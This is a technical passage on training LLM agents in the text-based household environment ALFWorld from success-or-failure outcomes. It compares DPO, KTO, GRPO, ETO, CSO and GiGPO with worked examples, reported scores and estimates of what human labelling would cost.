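These scores also depend heavily on the set-up. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 72.0% with GRPO, while Gao and colleagues reached only 45% to 53% with outcome rewards and a model more than five times as large. A gain over outcome reward is therefore meaningful only when both scores come from the same study.

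*R3L* also tests how well a model can locate mistakes. The researchers used human judgement and labels from another language model to identify the first mistake in 100 failed ALFWorld attempts. Qwen2.5-7B located the mistake to within one step 57% of the time early in training and 76% of the time later. Restarts from the right place then succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 43% from the wrong place. The researchers conclude that finding the mistake causes the later success, but some of the difference may arise because obvious mistakes are easier both to find and to fix.

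A model can therefore be bad at judging and improve with practice, but the skill may not carry over to new settings. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that trained step judges often fail to generalise across tasks or environments. Zhong and colleagues' feedback model did work in unfamiliar rooms, but the rooms and tasks were of the same kinds as in training.

According to the same paper, step-by-step labels from people are prohibitively expensive for such agents. If a person took one minute to read and mark a 20-step window, 10,000 windows would take about 170 hours. Asking for help less often would be more realistic. In the ALFWorld experiments of *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), an agent has 50 actions to finish a task and can ask a critic for advice at most three times. The critic there is also a language model, but a person could provide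 three short reviews per task.

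## Household tasks in text: learning from the outcome of whole attempts

ALFWorld automatically checks whether each attempt has met its goal, so researchers can get a good-or-bad mark without asking a person or a language model. Each mark covers up to 50 steps. Researchers turn these marks into training signals in three main ways: they pair a success with a failure and treat the pair as a preference label, use each mark on its own, or score each attempt against others at the same task.

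### Eight attempts at one task

In a hypothetical example, an agent tries eight times to put a heated potato on the countertop and succeeds on attempts 1 and 2. The table shows what each method gets from these eight outcomes, and what it would get if all eight were the same.

| Method | 2 of 8 succeed | All 8 fail | All 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 12 pairs | No pairs | No pairs |
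| Unpaired marks (KTO) | 2 good, 6 bad | 8 bad | 8 good |
| Scores relative to the group (GRPO) | +1.73 per success, −0.58 per failure | 0 for every attempt | 0 for every attempt |

**DPO**, or direct preference optimisation, learns from pairs. Matching each of the two successes with each of the six failures gives 2 × 6 = 12 of them. The method uses the Bradley–Terry model but needs no separate reward model. Let π(A) be the probability that the policy takes all the actions in attempt A, which is the product of the probabilities at each step. Let π_ref(A) be the same probability under a frozen copy of the policy from before training. If training should raise the reward R without moving the policy too far from the frozen copy, the best possible policy satisfies

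R(A) = β ln[π(A) / π_ref(A)] + β ln Z

Here β sets how strongly training discourages moving away from the frozen copy. Z is the same for every attempt at a task, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts the reward of a failure F from that of a success S. The loss then contains only probabilities that the two policies can supply:

loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(S) / π_ref(S)] − β ln[π(F) / π_ref(F)] )

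where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the success and halves that of the failure, the loss with β = 0.5 falls to 0.41. But it falls by the same amount if the success becomes half as likely and the failure one-eighth as likely, because only the gap between them counts. DPO can therefore make a good attempt rarer while the loss improves.

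**KTO**, or Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, needs no pairs. It takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains against losses. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, describe the method as follows. With r = ln[π(A) / π_ref(A)], the loss for one attempt is

good: w₁ × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

bad: w₂ × [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

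The reference point z measures how far the policy as a whole has moved from the frozen copy. If z is 0 and β is 0.5, doubling the probability of a success lowers its loss from 0.5 to 0.41, and halving the probability of a failure lowers its loss by the same amount. The weights w₁ and w₂ can compensate for unequal numbers of marks. With two successes and six failures, setting w₁ to three times w₂ gives both groups the same total weight.

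A KTO mark has little influence when r is far from z in either direction, whereas a DPO pair has the most influence when the policy strongly favours the wrong attempt. KTO may therefore be less affected by mistaken marks, but it may also fail to correct mistakes that the policy strongly favours. Jindal and colleagues tested their version on chat data, so their results don't show how well KTO works in ALFWorld.

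**GRPO**, or group relative policy optimisation, turns each outcome into a score:

score = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the eight outcomes have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. A success scores 0.75/0.43 ≈ +1.73 and a failure −0.25/0.43 ≈ −0.58. Rewards of 10 and 0 would give the same scores. Training then makes every action in the two successes more likely and every action in the six failures less likely, including any useful steps in the failures.

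Rarer outcomes get scores further from zero. If only one attempt had succeeded, it would score +2.65 and each failure would score −0.38. GRPO also collects new attempts after each update, while DPO and KTO can keep learning from stored attempts.

### Why twelve pairs contain only eight judgements

The eight good-or-bad marks convey at most 8 bits. All 12 preference labels follow from those marks alone, so they add nothing to what the teacher said. The same is true of the 45 comparisons that Pref-GUIDE made from ten ratings.

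A single labeling mistake can also affect several pairs. If attempt 2 had failed but someone had marked it as a success, 6 of the 12 pairs would rank one failed attempt above another.

A teacher who compared the attempts directly could add information. Eight attempts form 28 pairs, and the marks can rank only the 12 pairs that contain one success and one failure. In 15 of the other pairs both attempts failed, and in one both succeeded. A person might still rank two failures, for example by saying that heating the potato and leaving it in the microwave was better than never finding it.

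### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, DPO and GRPO have nothing to learn from. KTO still makes all eight less likely, but it doesn't indicate what the agent should do instead, and the probability may move to other failures.

This happens often at the start of training. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 16 ALFWorld tasks at a time, with eight attempts at each. In the first round, every attempt failed on 9 of the 16 tasks. The scores for attempts at each of those tasks differed only by a small penalty for invalid commands, so the agent learned nothing about the tasks from 72 of the 128 outcome marks.

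The untrained model completed 7.6% of the test tasks in familiar rooms. If every attempt at a training task had the same 7.6% chance of success, all eight attempts at a task would fail with probability 0.924⁸ ≈ 53%, close to the observed 9 in 16 (56%).

### ETO: pairing failures with demonstrations

One way round the problem is to take the successes from an expert. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Trial and Error* with exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO). They first trained Llama-2-7B by behaviour cloning on 3,321 demonstrations of ALFWorld tasks. The agent then attempted each task once, and where it failed, they used DPO to train it to prefer the demonstration to its own attempt.

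The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a critic alongside the policy to estimate future reward.

| Method | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, without training | 42.9 | 38.1 |
| Behaviour cloning | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Behaviour cloning, adding the agent's own successes | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| Behaviour cloning, then PPO | 22.1 | 29.1 |
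| Behaviour cloning, then ETO | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO completed 12 more of the 140 tasks in familiar rooms than behaviour cloning alone, and 7 more of the 134 in new rooms. Copying the agent's own successes helped less, so the failures contained useful information. PPO made the cloned policy much worse, which Song and colleagues attribute to unstable training and the all-or-nothing reward.

After a second and third round of attempts and training, the agent lost the improvement and did worse than it had after behaviour cloning. The researchers suggest that it overfitted, because each round used the same tasks and demonstrations.

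The demonstrations also mattered, because DPO was little help until the agent had some good attempts to build on. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the researchers tried DPO on pairs of an untrained model's own attempts, ranked by reward, and the average reward fell from 17.9 to 12.5. Copying the best of those attempts raised it to 48.4, and applying DPO afterwards raised it to 51.2.

ETO therefore needed more teaching than the 3,321 success marks on the agent's attempts. It also needed demonstrations, which averaged about 10 actions each and contained roughly 33,500 actions in total.

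### Comparing actions from the same point

ETO treats a failed attempt as if it had been wrong from the first step, which Song and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

Another problem is that two separate attempts usually diverge early. After that, the agent is in different situations in each, so it is hard to tell from their outcomes which action was better at any later point. When Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) formed pairs from separate attempts in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, 79.3% of the comparisons fell within the first fifth of the attempt.

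They instead return to a point partway through a successful attempt and have a larger model try a different action and play on to the end. The outcomes of the branches provide comparisons from the same state, 56.4% of which fell in the second half of the attempt. Training on these comparisons with DPO raised success by 8 percentage points in BabyAI and by 16 in BabaIsAI, a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules.

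Critical Step Optimization (CSO), introduced in February 2026, looks specifically for actions that can turn a failure into a success. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, describe the procedure:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and the system keeps the failures.
2. At each step of a failure, a stronger model suggests five other actions.
3. A language-model judge scores the original action and the suggestions from 0 to 1. The system keeps steps where the original scores below 0.45 and a suggestion scores above 0.65.
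4. The system returns to that step and substitutes the suggestion, and the agent itself continues to the end.
5. If the new attempt succeeds, DPO learns to prefer the suggested action to the original one in that state.

The formula is the same as for whole attempts, but with the probability of one action, π(a | s), in place of the probability of a whole attempt. Letting the agent finish the task ensures that it can use the better action.

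Li and colleagues tested CSO on an agent with 8 billion parameters that searches the web and uses other tools to answer questions, not in ALFWorld. On 103 questions from the GAIA benchmark, the agent answered 35.9% correctly before training with either method, 38.9% after ETO and 49.5% after CSO. The gain over ETO is about 11 questions.

| Version of CSO | Preference pairs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
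| Judge and outcome check | 671 | 49.5% |
| Outcome check only | 1,967 | 48.5% |
| Judge only | 4,126 | 43.6% |

Checking the outcome mattered more than adding pairs. With both checks, the system needed preference labels at only about 16% of the steps. But a successful branch doesn't prove that the new action caused the success. The agent behaves somewhat randomly, so it might also have succeeded after the original action. Replaying the original action several times would show how often the agent succeeds without the change.

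An agent can also learn from feedback on individual steps. *AMOR* (2024) describes an agent for knowledge-intensive tasks that follows fixed reasoning stages. After general training, the agent adapts to a new subject area through "process feedback", which covers its reasoning steps as well as its final answer. The paper's case studies illustrate the limits of adapting from outcomes alone. This method needs someone or something to judge the steps, whereas CSO needs a check on the outcome and a way to return to an earlier point.

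### GiGPO: step scores from final outcomes

Group-in-group policy optimisation (GiGPO) uses outcomes to assign credit to individual steps, without a judge or extra attempts. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* that an agent often returns to the same state, both within an attempt and across attempts at the same task. Their method finds these repeated states in the recorded attempts and compares what happened after each action taken there.

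An action k steps before the end of an attempt with final reward R receives the discounted outcome

G = γᵏ × R

with γ = 0.95. GiGPO compares this with the other outcomes from the same state and adds the result to the score for the whole attempt:

step score = (G − mean of G) / (standard deviation of G)

total score = GRPO score + step score

Suppose the agent reaches the open fridge twice in attempt 1 of the potato task. The first time, it leaves the potato and walks to a drawer. The second time, it takes the potato and later succeeds. In attempt 3, it reaches the same fridge but walks to the sink and eventually fails.

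| Action at the open fridge | Steps before the end | G | Step score | GRPO score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the potato | 6 | 0.74 | +1.00 | +1.73 | +2.7 |
| Walk to a drawer | 12 | 0.54 | +0.37 | +1.73 | +2.1 |
| Walk to the sink | Never succeeds | 0 | −1.37 | −0.58 | −1.9 |

GRPO gives the first two actions the same score because they were part of the same successful attempt. GiGPO scores taking the potato higher because it led to success sooner. The detour to the drawer still gets a positive score, so the correction is only partial.

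A model with 7 billion parameters completed 77.6% of ALFWorld tasks when trained with GRPO and 90.8% when trained with GiGPO. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the figures were 72.8% and 86.7%. More than 65% of the distinct states in a group of attempts occurred more than once, so many comparisons were possible. The extra calculations took about half a second of each training round, which lasted roughly six minutes.

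GiGPO also has no task signal when every attempt fails, and its comparisons can mislead when the same view appears at different stages of a task. An agent standing empty-handed at a countertop may have done nothing yet, or it may already have moved an object that the task requires. In the second case, it is more likely to succeed whatever it does next.

*Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) separates such cases by matching states on task progress as well as appearance. It also splits the eight attempts in half, taking pairs of actions from one half and using the outcomes in the other to determine which action the policy should prefer. The 7-billion-parameter agent reached 96.3%, compared with 94.8% for the method it built on. That difference is smaller than the variation between the older method's training runs.

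Fan and colleagues instead add a score for each step to the outcome scores. A general-purpose model estimates the probability that each step made progress, so the agent gets a signal even when all eight attempts fail. In familiar rooms, adding these step scores to GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 66.3% to 90.0%. The agent reached 80% success in validation tests after 70 rounds, while GiGPO took 120 and GRPO had not reached that level after 150. The general-purpose model's judgements cost less than $20 per training run.

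### Scores in late 2026

In November 2026, Du, Liu and colleagues reported in *Depth Before Breadth* that a model with 7 billion parameters reached 96.1% success in ALFWorld, 18.5 percentage points above GRPO and 5.3 above GiGPO. They start training the agent near the end of a successful reference attempt. Each time the agent reliably finishes from the current starting point, they move that point three steps back, until it reaches the beginning.

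At each stage, the agent makes eight short runs from the starting point. It then tries twice to finish the task from each distinct place those runs reach. If both tries succeed from one place and both fail from another, the steps leading to the first place get the credit. If one try succeeds and the other fails from the same place, the steps taken after that place get the credit. The method therefore credits reaching a good position separately from making use of it, with success or failure as the only reward.

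The lead over GRPO and GiGPO is less certain than it appears. Du and colleagues took both baselines' results from earlier publications, and their method also needs successful reference attempts and the ability to restart partway through a task. *BLPO* (2026) lists GiGPO at 93.3% in familiar rooms with a model of the same size, which would reduce the lead over GiGPO from 5.3 points to 2.8.

Other recent scores are slightly higher. *AttnSR* (2026), which adds step rewards to PPO, reports success on 266 of the 274 test tasks (97.1%) in a single run. In the same paper, PPO alone reached 91.2%, whereas Feng and colleagues had measured 80.4% with their larger model. *TSBPO* (2026) reports 97.8% in familiar rooms and 96.6% in new ones for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, after supervised training on the environment. It also warns that starting points and test procedures differ between publications.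 Success rates this high make it hard to tell from ALFWorld which method is better.

### What the marks would cost if people gave them

Feng and colleagues trained each agent for 150 rounds, with 16 tasks per round and eight attempts at each:

150 × 16 × 8 = 19,200 attempts

Zhang and colleagues used 250 rounds of the same size, or 32,000 attempts in total. Each attempt can contain more than 20,000 tokens, but marking it takes almost no work because a program checks the goal conditions. Someone had to write those conditions once, but they work for any number of attempts.

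At one minute per attempt, a person would need 320 hours to mark 19,200 attempts, which would cost about $2,300 at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Researchers usually repeat training three times to measure the effect of chance, which would triple the cost. Checking only the final state might take five seconds per attempt, or 27 hours in total, but a reviewer who sees a potato on the countertop can't tell whether the agent heated it.

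Waiting for the marks would also slow training down. With the smaller model, a GiGPO round takes about six minutes of machine time and produces 128 attempts. One person would need more than two hours to mark them, so about 21 people would have to work at once to keep up. For ETO, one person would need 55 hours to give all 3,321 marks and could do so after all the attempts were over, but ETO also depends on thousands of demonstrations.

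People would make mistakes that the program does not. If a reviewer gets 5% of the marks wrong, the chance of at least one false success in a group of eight failures is 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%. When there is exactly one false success, GRPO gives that attempt a score of +2.65 and trains the agent to repeat it, whereas correct marks would have left the policy unchanged.

Much of the effort would also be wasted, because an agent trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed. Early in training, most groups contain only failures. Once the agent succeeds 96% of the time on every task, all eight attempts succeed in about 72% of groups. A program can easily give thousands of uninformative marks, but a person's time would be better used on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.
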